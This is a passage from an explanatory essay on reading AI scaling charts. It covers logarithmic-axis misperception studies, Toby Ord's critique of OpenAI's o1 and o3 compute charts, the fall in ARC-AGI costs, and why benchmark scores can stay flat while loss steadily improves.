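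Logarithmic axes seem to make amounts harder to judge and rates easier. The sample was a small group of students, but the finding explains why earlier studies had disagreed. Computer science students did no better than foreign language students at first, but they gained more from a short lesson on the two scales.

### Judgments of danger and policy

It is less clear that a misread chart changes what people want done. *Graphs with logarithmic axes distort lay judgments* (Ryan and Evers, 2021) reports a series of experiments with paid online participants. In one, 265 people saw charts of COVID-19 in four countries and rated its growth on a seven-point scale. The average rating was 5.3 with linear charts and 4.5 with logarithmic ones. Ratings of danger differed much less, at 5.85 and 5.67. In a larger experiment with 891 people, logarithmic charts lowered ratings of growth, danger and the need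 for government action, as well as people's intentions to wear masks and keep their distance.

Ryan and Evers have weaker evidence that logarithmic axes make forecasts less accurate. They found larger errors in the logarithmic group in two studies, with 266 and 403 participants, but only after changing how they handled outliers and which statistical model they used. The tests they had registered in advance showed no difference. The axis also made no difference when 384 people ranked three countries by how soon their cases would double.

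In another experiment, Ryan and Evers compared logarithmic charts with each other. People rated growth and danger lower for curves that bent towards the horizontal than for straight ones. Ryan and Evers suggest that people may be judging by the steepness of the line, but the evidence is imperfect because the bending curves came from countries where the outbreak was slowing. If they are right, this matters for scaling charts, because the steepness of their lines depends largely on the axis ranges the software sets.

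Explaining the scale helped only partly. A video of under two minutes about logarithmic charts reduced the charts' effect on ratings of growth and danger but did not remove it. In the 265-person study, only 43 per cent of participants could identify the main feature of a logarithmic chart after both kinds of chart were explained to them at the end.

Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues (2020), in *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases*, found no effect of either type of chart on attitudes. They randomly assigned 2,500 Canadians to see a linear chart of the country's cases, a logarithmic one, or no chart. The three groups gave nearly identical answers on whether they supported the stay-at-home order and when they expected people to return to work. The team suggests that Canadians had either already made up their minds or already seen many charts of both kinds. There was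 also little room for a chart to raise support, since 54 per cent of respondents chose the maximum of 10. The study did not test whether respondents understood the charts.

Romano and colleagues' policy findings are closer to this null result than their paper's title suggests. In the plain comparison of the two groups, the axis had no statistically significant effect at the usual 5 per cent level on worry about the health crisis, support for closing businesses, mask use or a tax to pay for masks. The effects appear when the regressions also control for factors such as how well participants understood the chart and how accurate their predictions were. The chart people saw affects these factors, so controlling for them can create differences that the random assignment did not produce. There is good evidence that people misread logarithmic axes, but the effect on their opinions varies from study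 to study.

### From case counts to compute

The COVID-19 experiments all used a logarithmic vertical axis and an ordinary horizontal scale of dates. Menge and colleagues made both axes logarithmic. They had also wanted to test charts with a single logarithmic axis, but Menge explains that they dropped the idea to keep the survey's design manageable. Nobody appears to have published an experiment on charts with a logarithmic compute axis, or on log-x charts of any kind. Randomized studies in *How People Understand Risk Matrices* come fairly close, because the grids that officials use to sort hazards by likelihood and impact often have logarithmic categories along their sides. But a grid has no line whose slope could mislead readers.

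Menge undertook the survey partly because of a manuscript by "brilliant authors" who had misinterpreted the linear-log graph at the centre of their own paper. Linear-log is the usual technical name for a log-x chart.

Without direct tests of how people read compute axes, we can only infer it from these studies. The most common mistake participants made was reading a logarithmic scale as a linear one. On a vertical axis, this makes fast growth look slower than it is, whereas on a horizontal compute axis it would lead readers to underestimate how much more compute each improvement takes.

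A hypothetical model solves 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent of a set of tasks when it spends $1, $10, $100 and $1,000 per task. Going from 20 to 40 per cent costs an extra $9 per task, and going from 60 to 80 per cent costs an extra $900. On a chart with a logarithmic x-axis, the four points form a straight line, so someone who reads the axis as linear will conclude that each gain costs about the same.

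Mistaking such a line for cheap, steady progress is the opposite error to mistaking an ordinary curve for a plateau. The results of Melnik-Leroy and colleagues suggest that the log-x chart is still useful for estimating what the next tenfold increase in compute will bring, but not for judging how much that increase will cost.

### OpenAI's o1 charts and brute force

Toby Ord, a philosopher, warned about this error in two essays that the research organization Forethought published in January 2025, *The Scaling Paradox* and *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*. The second essay gave the log-x chart its name. The essays' main example is OpenAI's pair of o1 charts, which show AIME accuracy rising in nearly straight lines. One chart has training compute on the horizontal axis, and the other has inference compute, the computing power that a finished model uses while it works on an answer.

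Both compute axes are logarithmic, and neither has any numbers. A reader can see that more compute helped but can't work out how much more it would take to gain another ten points of accuracy, because a line covering a hundredfold increase in compute looks the same as one covering a millionfold increase.

Ord contrasts these charts with the familiar chart of Moore's law, which puts the number of transistors on a chip on a logarithmic vertical axis. A straight line on that chart represents exponential growth, so progress looks slower than it is. When the horizontal axis is logarithmic instead, a straight line makes progress look faster than it is, because the input has to grow exponentially to produce it. Computer scientists commonly call a problem intractable, at least by the method in use, if the resources needed to solve it grow exponentially. Such growth is also typical of brute force,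 which means repeating the same simple attempt many times.

Ord compared o1's results with those of a 2024 paper that did use brute force. "Large Language Monkeys" ran language models tens, hundreds or thousands of times on each problem in five mathematics and programming benchmarks, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. This is practical only where answers are easy to check. On charts with a logarithmic x-axis, the results looked roughly straight between about 20 and 80 per cent of problems solved, much like o1's.

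A little probability shows why. If one attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a benchmark has four equal groups of problems, and a model's chance p of solving a problem in one attempt is 0.1 in the first group, 0.01 in the second, 0.001 in the third and 0.0001 in the fourth. With 10 attempts at each problem, the model solves 19 per cent of them on average. With 100, 1,000 and 10,000 attempts, it solves 43, 68 and 91 per cent. The model learns nothing between attempts, but each tenfold increase in compute adds about 24 points because it makes the model likely to solve the problems in another group.

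Ord argued that OpenAI's charts can't show whether o1 works by brute force or by a better method, because both would produce a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic x-axis. He guessed that o1 does better than brute force, since otherwise it probably wouldn't have taken so long to develop.

### The o3 results

In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, and a chart with a logarithmic x-axis again showed the results. The benchmark this time was ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that are easy for people but had been very hard for language models. Versions of o1 had scored between 8 and 32 per cent. The two settings of o3 scored 76 and 88 per cent, and many people concluded that three months of work had nearly solved the benchmark.

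The o3 points were higher on the chart, but also much further to the right. By Ord's reading, o3's lower-compute setting used over 10 times the compute of o1's lowest-compute setting, and its higher-compute setting used over 1,000 times as much. A single puzzle cost about $3,000 at the higher setting, though an untrained person would solve it for about $3. The chart had no points where o1 and o3 used the same amount of compute, so nobody could tell how much of the higher score came from a better model. OpenAI had also tuned o3, but not o1, for this benchmark.

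A thousandfold difference in cost takes up only three tenfold steps on the chart. Ord converted that difference into time using Epoch AI's estimates, which implied at the time that better algorithms and cheaper hardware together cut the cost of a given result about fourfold a year. At that rate, a thousandfold reduction takes five years. Ord thought OpenAI had offered a glimpse of what would be affordable in 2030, and that AI systems would probably take somewhat less than six years to score above 88 per cent at a human price.

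It took less than 14 months. ARC Prize, the organization behind the benchmark, records the cost per task next to each score. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 75 per cent for $0.49 a task in November 2025, while the preview version of o3 had cost $200 a task for the same score. A score of 87.5 per cent still cost a presumed $44 a task. Gemini 3.1 Pro then scored 98 per cent for $0.52 a task, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. The Longterm Wiki's (2026) copy of the leaderboard, dated 19 March 2026, includes that model. The table adds two results from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*.

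| Model | Score on ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, cheaper setting | 75% | $200 |
| o3 preview, more expensive setting | 88% | about $3,000 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | $0.49 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | $0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, lowest effort | 88.0% | $0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, highest effort | 92.5% | $2.33 |

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the two people who tried the benchmark's original private tasks scored 97 and 98 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore roughly matched them, though on a different set of tasks, for a sixth of Ord's human price. At a fourfold fall per year, a cost of $3,000 would have dropped to about $600 in that time.

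Some of the drop may be specific to this case. The $3,000 is uncertain, since the *Addendum* gives only "over $1K" for the same result. That result came from a preview model, and The Decoder reports that the o3 OpenAI later released differed from it substantially. Developers may also have become good at ARC puzzles in particular. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes a company that reached 75 per cent on the harder ARC-AGI-2 with a custom reasoning strategy, which one observer thought might not transfer to other problems. The costs in the table are also based largely on developers' prices, which don't necessarily reflect the compute used.

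Even so, the fourfold rate was too low for AI in general. At Roodman and Bye's average across benchmarks, a 13-fold fall in cost each year, a thousandfold reduction would take 2.7 years. At their 75-fold rate for scores that a model has only just reached, it would take 1.6 years. Ord did warn that a rate estimated from training might be wrong for inference. He also read the o3 chart correctly, and his objection to calling its result three months of progress was sound on the evidence of the time, but he was wrong to treat the high cost as a lasting obstacle.

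### What real improvement would look like

A high score on a chart with a logarithmic x-axis might come from an old system with a much larger budget, so Ord wanted to compare whole curves. A new model can shift the curve to the left, giving the same results for a fixed fraction of the cost. Ord did not consider this great progress when costs grow exponentially. A steeper curve would be better, and so would a higher ceiling, such as when earlier methods level off at 40 per cent on a benchmark and a new one at 80 per cent.

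Ord's example of a steeper curve comes from game-playing programs. A simple program that looks d moves ahead, with b possible moves at each turn, has to examine about b^d positions. Alpha-beta pruning skips branches that can't affect the choice of move, and at best it reduces the number to about b^(d/2). The number still grows exponentially with d, but the program can now look twice as far ahead with the same compute, so the line on a log-x chart becomes twice as steep. Ord also pointed to a chart by the evaluator METR, which gave people and language models different amounts of time for machine-learning research tasks. At the end of 2024, the human curve was visibly steeper than the models' curves.

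He was too dismissive of leftward shifts. If a model gains 20 points for each tenfold increase in compute, cutting costs a thousandfold adds 60 points at a fixed budget, as long as the line stays straight. On ARC-AGI-1, a cost reduction of about that size turned a demonstration that cost a thousand times as much as human labour into a service that cost less than human labour.

Ord asked developers to publish results for each model at several levels of compute, with some overlap with the levels used for older models, and to include curves for brute force and for people. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now does part of this. It shows the cost of every result and draws a line connecting each model's results at different levels of reasoning. These lines typically level off as reasoning time grows. Claude Opus 4.8 gained 3.5 points on ARC-AGI-1 when its cost per task rose from $0.67 to $0.91,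 but only half a point when the cost rose from $1.04 to $2.33.

Numbered axes also let readers compare models at similar cost, which was impossible for o1 and o3. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 23 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro at almost the same cost per task ($0.52 versus $0.49), so a bigger budget can't explain the improvement. But one data point per model isn't enough to tell whether the curve moved left, became steeper or gained a higher ceiling.

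A model's position on such a chart can also depend on the software around it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two results for one model on the newest version of the benchmark, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments. With the standard software, which lets the model carry forward its own notes, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent at a total cost of $26,000. With software that also preserved the model's reasoning between requests, it scored 99.9 per cent for $19,000. On a chart with only the first result, a higher score would have seemed to require more spending.

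### Whether poor returns matter

A developer's return depends on what customers will pay for a better model, which, as Ord himself points out, may rise much faster than a benchmark score. Suppose a score rises by 20 points for every tenfold increase in compute. If each 20-point gain also makes the model ten times as valuable, value grows in proportion to compute, offsetting the exponential cost. If each gain makes the model 20 times as valuable, returns to spending increase, which would help explain why a few companies each invest as much as they can. If each gain makes it only three times as valuable, returns to spending decrease.

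Readers cannot get these multipliers from a chart of accuracy, because the score's scale is partly a matter of choice. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares two popular measures of AI progress. An index that combines many benchmarks rises in a nearly straight line over time, while the length of task that a model can complete rises exponentially. The essay argues that these are essentially the same picture with a transformed vertical axis, and that neither is truer than the other. Logarithmic returns on one measure can therefore be power-law returns on another. The compute behind each step is the same on both measures, but whether the gain counts as small depends on the unit.

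Another reply draws on Wright's law, named after the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright. Under this law, the cost of making a product falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number made so far doubles. At 20 per cent, a rate often given for solar panels, halving the cost takes about 8.6 times the cumulative output, and halving it again takes another factor of 8.6. This is a power law like those for loss, and on ordinary axes it has the same early drop and long level stretch. Few people would call solar power a failure on that account, and a technology can transform its industry even if each equal gain needs ever larger inputs.

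Compute scaling differs from Wright's law in two ways. A 20 per cent learning rate under Wright's law corresponds to an exponent of 0.32, compared with 0.050 for compute in the 2020 scaling laws. Manufacturers also move along Wright's curve by selling their products, so customers pay for each step as it happens, whereas an AI developer has to pay for a training run before it has anything to sell.

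Ord resolves the paradox by separating progress over time from progress per unit of resources. AI improved remarkably quickly in the years of rapid scaling, and much of the improvement came from scale. But the resources behind it grew far faster than any measure of quality, so the return on each dollar or operation was probably getting worse. He grants that quadrupling the size of training runs every year is an impressive logistical feat, but he counts it as growth in the resources used rather than in the results. In his view, the smoothness of the scaling laws shows that scaling is predictable but does not show that it is efficient.

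On this account, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, had good reason to be impressed by the same laws. They saw that spending could increase a great deal. A large company could afford even a training run thousands of times larger than any before it, and a system that could do much of the world's work would be worth the price. If the revenue from each model covers the cost of the next, a developer can keep scaling up, however inefficiently, until electricity, chips or training data run short.

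## Why task scores can look flat while loss keeps falling

A model's loss can fall exactly as a scaling law predicts while its benchmark scores barely move, because several steps separate the loss from the score. The loss reflects the probability the model assigns to each correct token, those probabilities determine its chance of answering correctly, and a scoring rule converts its answers into a score. Each step can flatten part of the curve, usually where scores are very low or very high.

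### From average loss to one right answer

The loss in a scaling law is an average over ordinary text, and a benchmark may depend on only a small part of that text. Suppose loss is measured on 1,000 tokens, ten of which are answers to sums. A better model cuts the loss on each of those ten tokens from 3 to 1 and does no better on the rest. Its overall loss falls by only 0.02, about as much as the random variation between Kaplan and colleagues' training runs. But a token's probability is e^(−loss), so the chance of getting each answer right rises from 5 to 37 per cent. If the model had instead improved by 0.02 on each of the other 990 tokens, its overall loss would have fallen by about the same amount with no improvement in arithmetic.

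Arithmetic also has a lower loss floor than ordinary text, because a sum has only one right continuation. The loss on it can fall almost to zero, so a model can score close to 100 per cent in arithmetic even if its overall loss never drops below 1.7 or 1.8.

### Answers that need every token right

Many benchmarks give a mark only if the whole answer is correct. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, worked out what this rule does to a smooth curve. If a model has the same chance p of getting each token right, and the tokens are independent, its chance of getting all n tokens right is

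pⁿ = e^(−n × loss)

where the loss is the loss per token of the answer.

| Accuracy per token | Loss per token | Score on 5-token answers | Score on 50-token answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.105 | 59% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 0.051 | 77% | 8% |
| 99% | 0.010 | 95% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 99.5% | 95% |

Raising per-token accuracy from 90 to 95 per cent halves the loss but adds only 7 points to the score on 50-token answers. Raising it from 95 to 99 per cent adds 53 points. On five-token answers, each of these improvements adds about 18 points, so the same model would seem to improve steadily on the short answers and suddenly on the long ones.

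A small test can hide the early gains completely. A model with a 0.5 per cent chance of answering each question correctly will score zero on a 100-question test about six times out of ten.

A logarithmic compute axis makes the rise look even more sudden. Suppose a score grows in exact proportion to compute, from 0.01 per cent at 10¹⁹ operations to 0.1, 1, 10 and then 100 per cent at 10²³. On linear axes, this is a straight line. With a logarithmic compute axis, the score stays at or below 10 per cent for the first three quarters of the chart's width, then rises 90 points in the last quarter.

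Curves of this kind started a long dispute. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and argued that extrapolating from smaller models can't predict such abilities. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the scoring rule produced most of the apparent jumps in ability. They tested four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on the longer answers rose sharply with model size when every digit had to be right, but the improvement was smooth when they counted the wrong tokens in the same outputs. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance.

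They also looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks on which other researchers had reported emergent abilities. More than 92 per cent of those reports relied on just two of the 39 measures, exact match and the right-or-wrong marking of multiple-choice questions.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens are not independent. A model that has learned to carry digits tends to get a whole sum right, while one that hasn't tends to make several errors at once. Their measured scores still fell with answer length roughly as the formula predicts. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, concludes that smoother measures remove some jumps but not all. For example, when researchers train the same model from several random starting points, the results can split into a group with the ability and a group without it. Quanta Magazine likewise reported that other scientists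 did not think the 2023 paper had ruled out emergence entirely. Reading charts requires only the more modest point that a score near zero is compatible with steady underlying improvement.

### Progress below the flat stretch

A newer method can measure some of that hidden improvement. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) studied Delphi, a series of models trained by one recipe with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, every model trained with fewer than 10²² operations scored between 0.5 and 2 per cent, while the largest model scored 25.9 per cent.

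The team then gave the models varying amounts of help. In one version, each prompt included a worked solution with some of its words hidden. With half the words hidden, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ operations upwards scored above 7 per cent, and scores rose smoothly with compute. In another version, a stronger model that could see the solution helped choose each token. More help raised scores in much the same way as more compute, so the team could fit a single S-shaped formula to both and then set the help to zero.

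The formula used the stronger model's help and only Delphi models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, and it predicted the largest model's unaided score to within 3 points. A standard curve fitted to the same models' unaided scores missed by 13 points. Standard curves can miss by much more, because many different curves fit a row of scores near zero. The standard method, applied to the two smallest models of another family, Qwen2.5, predicted a score of nearly 100 per cent on a mathematics contest for a model that scored 12 per cent.

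The hinted forecasts depend on careful measurement. On Delphi, their average error was 3.3 points when the team trained most of the models several times from different random starting points, but 10.2 points with only the original runs. The method also needs a correct worked solution for every problem.

### How wrong options break the link

Even on multiple-choice tests, which don't require a long answer, a model can assign a higher probability to the right answer and still get the question wrong, because the result also depends on the probabilities it assigns to the wrong options.

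Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed the calculation of multiple-choice accuracy question by question for five model families and twelve benchmarks. The calculation starts with the probability that the model gives to the right answer out of everything it could have written. This is then divided by the total probability of the listed options. The model is scored as correct if the right answer has the largest share.

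On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles, the correlation between scores and training compute weakened with each scoring step. For about 90 per cent of questions, the right answer's log-probability had a correlation above 0.75 with compute. Dividing the right answer's probability by the total probability of the listed options reduced that share to 40 per cent. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

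In the paper's example, a model puts a probability of 0.4 on the right answer to a four-option question. The model answers correctly if it spreads the other 0.6 evenly, because each wrong option then gets only 0.2. It answers incorrectly if it puts all 0.6 on one wrong option, even though the probability of the right answer is still 0.4.

A better model can even get a question wrong that a weaker one got right. Suppose the probability of the right answer, among all possible texts, rises from 2 to 4 per cent, while that of a plausible wrong answer rises from 1 to 5 per cent. The loss on the right answer has fallen by 0.69, but the model now chooses the wrong one. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options do generally increase together as compute grows, presumably because a better model gives more probability to any sensible-looking answer.

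Averaging over many questions doesn't cancel these effects. When probability moves from one wrong option to another, the score stays the same if both remain below the right answer, but the model loses a mark if one rises above it. The 2023 paper had recommended the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities, to smooth out jumps. The 2024 paper found that the Brier score, though smoother, did not restore the link with compute, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

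### Constant progress in odds near the top

Scores must flatten again as they approach 100 per cent, but the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) can keep rising without limit. The table shows a hypothetical model family in which every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds by four.

| Training compute | Odds of success | Score | Gain in points | Failures per 1,000 questions |
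|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% | | 500 |
| 10 | 4 to 1 | 80% | 30 | 200 |
| 100 | 16 to 1 | 94.1% | 14.1 | 59 |
| 1,000 | 64 to 1 | 98.5% | 4.3 | 15 |
| 10,000 | 256 to 1 | 99.6% | 1.1 | 4 |

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, but the gain in points shrinks from 30 to about 1. Someone who looks only at the scores will see a plateau after the third row, although the next tenfold increase removes about three quarters of the remaining failures. The curve is symmetrical. With a tenth, a hundredth and a thousandth of the starting compute, the scores would be 20, 5.9 and 1.5 per cent, so a chart with a logarithmic compute axis has a flat start, a steep middle and a flat end. If the logarithm of the odds is plotted on the same axis instead of the score, all the points lie on one straight line.

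Real scores often have roughly this shape. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) collected results for about 7,000 versions of language models on six benchmarks. For each level of pre-training compute, it estimated the score that only the best 2 per cent of models exceed after post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and solve problems. An S-shaped function of log compute fitted this threshold about as well as a much more flexible curve. At 10²⁴ operations, the estimated threshold was 83 per cent on IFEval, a test of following instructions, but only 42 per cent on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

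This supports the general shape of the table but not its exact numbers, since the fitted curves can level off below 100 per cent. On four of the six benchmarks, a curve fitted to older models still worked for those released in the next few months. On hard mathematics problems, the edge for models with 13 billion parameters kept rising, from 3 per cent in the earliest part of the data to 94 per cent in the latest. Extra training data may explain some of that rise, since the comparison held size constant but not compute. Still, a ceiling that seems to come from a model's size can instead reflect the training methods of the time.

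Faulty questions create another kind of ceiling. If 5 per cent of a benchmark's official answers are wrong, and a model never happens to match them, the scores in the table become 47.5, 76, 89, 93.5 and 94.6 per cent. Odds calculated from these scores no longer grow by a constant factor but by 3.5-fold at the first step and only 1.2-fold at the last, so progress seems to slow on this scale as well. The ceiling is an assumption, like the floor in a loss curve, and assuming the wrong value makes a straight line look curved.

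### Predicting scores before training

Developers want to predict a model's scores before they pay to train it, and their attempts also test how regularly scores change with compute. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, trained 16 small models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and made their predictions in two steps. They used a Chinchilla-type formula to predict the loss on each task's correct answers from the number of parameters and training tokens, then an S-shaped curve to convert that loss into a score. Together, the small models used about 1 per cent of the compute of the two models whose scores the team wanted to predict. One had 7 billion parameters and was trained on 4 trillion tokens, and the other had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 5 trillion.

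| Task | 7B predicted | 7B actual | 13B predicted | 13B actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 48.4% | 49.0% | 51.3% | 51.6% |
| HellaSwag | 82.5% | 81.3% | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| PIQA | 81.2% | 82.0% | 82.1% | 83.0% |
| Social IQa | 58.7% | 59.9% | 59.9% | 61.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | 75.7% | 72.6% | 77.6% | 74.1% |
| OpenBookQA | 44.2% | 49.4% | 44.9% | 48.6% |
| ARC-Easy | 76.6% | 84.6% | 77.2% | 87.2% |
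| ARC-Challenge | 51.5% | 61.9% | 52.7% | 63.8% |

The first four predictions were within about 2 points, while the other four were off by 6.9 points on average. For ARC-Challenge, the method predicted a gain of just over one point from the smaller target model to the larger, and both predictions were more than 10 points too low. The errors of the two steps added up because the first overestimated the loss and the second underestimated the score at a given loss. Bhagia and colleagues also left out two tasks because the small models' scores on them did not rise steadily.

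The format of a test's questions also affects whether scores look flat. The team compared the probabilities of the full answer texts. They note that when a prompt instead lists the options and asks for a letter, models show no ability until they have several billion parameters. All 16 small models would have been on the flat part of the curve in that format.

A year later, researchers at Apple tried to do without the loss step. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted accuracy Q directly to training compute C:

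−ln Q = A/C^α

A and α are constants for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, the team first rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores zero. They ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and tested the models on 12 benchmarks. They used runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations to predict the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger, with an average error of 2.0 points. The error was largest on GSM8K, at 5.6 points. In a comparison on the same models, the direct law had an average error of 1.5 points, against 4.4 and 4.7 for two two-step methods, even though the two-step curves often fitted the smaller models better.

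Krajewski and colleagues don't explain why the law has this form, but exact-match scoring would produce it. Under it, −ln Q = n × loss, so if the loss on the answer's tokens follows a power law with no floor, −ln Q does too.

The direct law and the constant-odds law can predict nearly the same high scores but very different low ones. In the next table, both laws give 50 per cent at a compute of 1 and 80 per cent at a compute of 10.

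| Training compute | Constant growth in odds | Direct law of Krajewski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 12% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 80% | 80% |
| 100 | 94.1% | 93.1% |
| 1,000 | 98.5% | 97.7% |

Both laws predict that scores will flatten near the top, so flattening there is not evidence against either. At a hundredth of the starting compute, one law predicts a score that an ordinary test would detect, while the other predicts a score of almost zero. The Apple team excluded runs that scored less than 5 points above chance because those scores were too noisy, so their results provide little evidence about the bottom of the curve.

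### Why the studies disagree

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) are much more pessimistic in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found only 18 (39 per cent) where scores improved predictably as loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse, changed direction, jumped suddenly, varied too much or showed no trend.

Changes in the set-up could also reverse a conclusion. Models trained on one dataset seemed to learn a question-answering task sooner than models trained on another when the team measured loss on ordinary web text, but the order flipped when they measured it on computer code. One group found no steady trend on CommonsenseQA, while another found a clean one using questions with more answer choices and a set-up that differed in other details. BoolQ seemed to have no trend in one set of models only because their losses covered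 too narrow a range.

In contrast, *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports that scores on every task it tested followed a single curve that moved in one direction with loss. This held for models of 14 million to 600 million parameters and for two ways of reusing limited training data. Krajewski and colleagues fitted all 12 of their benchmarks.

Much of this disagreement comes from how the teams defined success. Lourie and colleagues required a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, and they classed an S-shaped rise as irregular because it is hard to extrapolate. The other two papers would accept such a rise. Lourie and colleagues also kept tasks that a developer might have dropped, whereas Bhagia and colleagues excluded two in advance. The more optimistic results come from models trained in nearly the same way, and they may not hold if the training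 data changes. When the Apple team trained models on a single collection of web text, the models scored no better than chance on code and mathematics. The 39 per cent figure is therefore a good reason to check each task before relying on a forecast, but it is not a general failure rate for such laws.

Researchers also disagree about how useful loss itself is. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include all three researchers who wrote the 2025 critique, argues that averaging the loss discards useful information. The group trained a small neural network to predict a model's later scores from its early scores and the probabilities of individual tokens. On 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves based on average loss. Each method had an advantage, since the curves used the true later loss and the network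 used scores from the first fifth of each training run. Those early scores were so informative that a version of the network given no loss data still beat the curves on nine of ten standard tasks.

Loss is an even weaker guide when the models come from different developers. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) ranked 18 reasoning models on six hard benchmarks. Rankings by loss on generic web text had an average correlation of only 0.36 with the models' benchmark rankings. Rankings by how well each model predicted expert solutions to the problems reached 0.81. Models with equal loss can differ in ability, and how well loss predicts ability depends heavily on the text used to measure it.

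The forecasts also differ widely in how far they extrapolate. The table shows the gap between the most compute used for fitting and the most used for testing.

| Study | Basis of the forecast | Increase in compute | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krajewski and colleagues | compute | 6.7 times | 2.0 points on average, 12 tasks |
| Hu and colleagues | early scores and token probabilities | 5 times, within one run | 2.0 points on average, 66 tasks |
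| Bhagia and colleagues | loss on right answers | about 200 times | 4.2 points on average, 8 tasks |
| van Adrichem and colleagues | compute and hints | 1,000 times | under 3 points, 1 task |

The Apple team compared the two methods over only a short range, so the direct law's smaller error doesn't show that it would beat the two-step method over a 200-fold increase. Zhang and colleagues tested their curves on newer models within the range they had already covered and did not extrapolate to larger amounts of compute.

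Combining tasks can make scores look more predictable. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) predicted an overall score of 0.384 on a suite of tasks by estimating answer loss from compute, then accuracy from answer loss. The measured score was 0.387. This is an easier test than predicting the score on a single task, since errors in opposite directions partly cancel, and the conversion from loss to accuracy used measurements from the same set of experiments.

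### Small gains per step and longer tasks

A nearly flat score can also conceal a large change in the length of task that a model can finish. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from the same formula as exact-match marking. If a model gets each step right with probability p and cannot recover from a mistake, its chance of completing t steps is pᵗ. Setting this to one half gives the length at which the model succeeds half the time:

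t = ln 0.5 / ln p

A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without failing. At 99.5 per cent, that number rises to about 138. The score on a single-step test has risen by only half a percentage point, but the number of steps has doubled because the failure rate has halved.

The constant-odds table shows the same effect. If its questions were the steps of a longer task, scores of 80, 94.1, 98.5 and 99.6 per cent would correspond to half-success lengths of about 3, 11, 45 and 178 steps. The length roughly quadruples with each tenfold increase in compute, even as the gain in score shrinks from 14.1 percentage points to 1.1.

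Sinha and colleagues use this to explain how the evaluator METR could find task lengths growing exponentially over time while short tests showed slowing progress. Starting from a single step, the half-success length doubles five times as accuracy per step rises from 50 to 71, 84, 92, 96 and 98 per cent, so each doubling requires a smaller gain in accuracy. METR estimated at the time that task length was doubling every seven months, and in November 2026 it put the current rate at about every 3.6 months.

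Returns to compute can still diminish, in the sense used for scaling laws, when the measure is task length. In the example, ten times the compute gives four times the length, so each extra step takes more operations than the last. If failures fell as slowly as the illustrative reducible loss, doubling the length would take about 88 times the compute. Length would grow faster than compute only if a tenfold increase in compute cut failures more than tenfold. The "illusion" in the paper's title is therefore the belief that a small gain in a short-task score must mean a small gain in usefulness.

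The team tested how long models stay accurate on a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. Each prompt listed common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The models came from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families and had 4 billion to 32 billion parameters. Most were almost perfect on the first turn. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50 per cent accuracy within 15 turns when it had to answer without writing out its reasoning.

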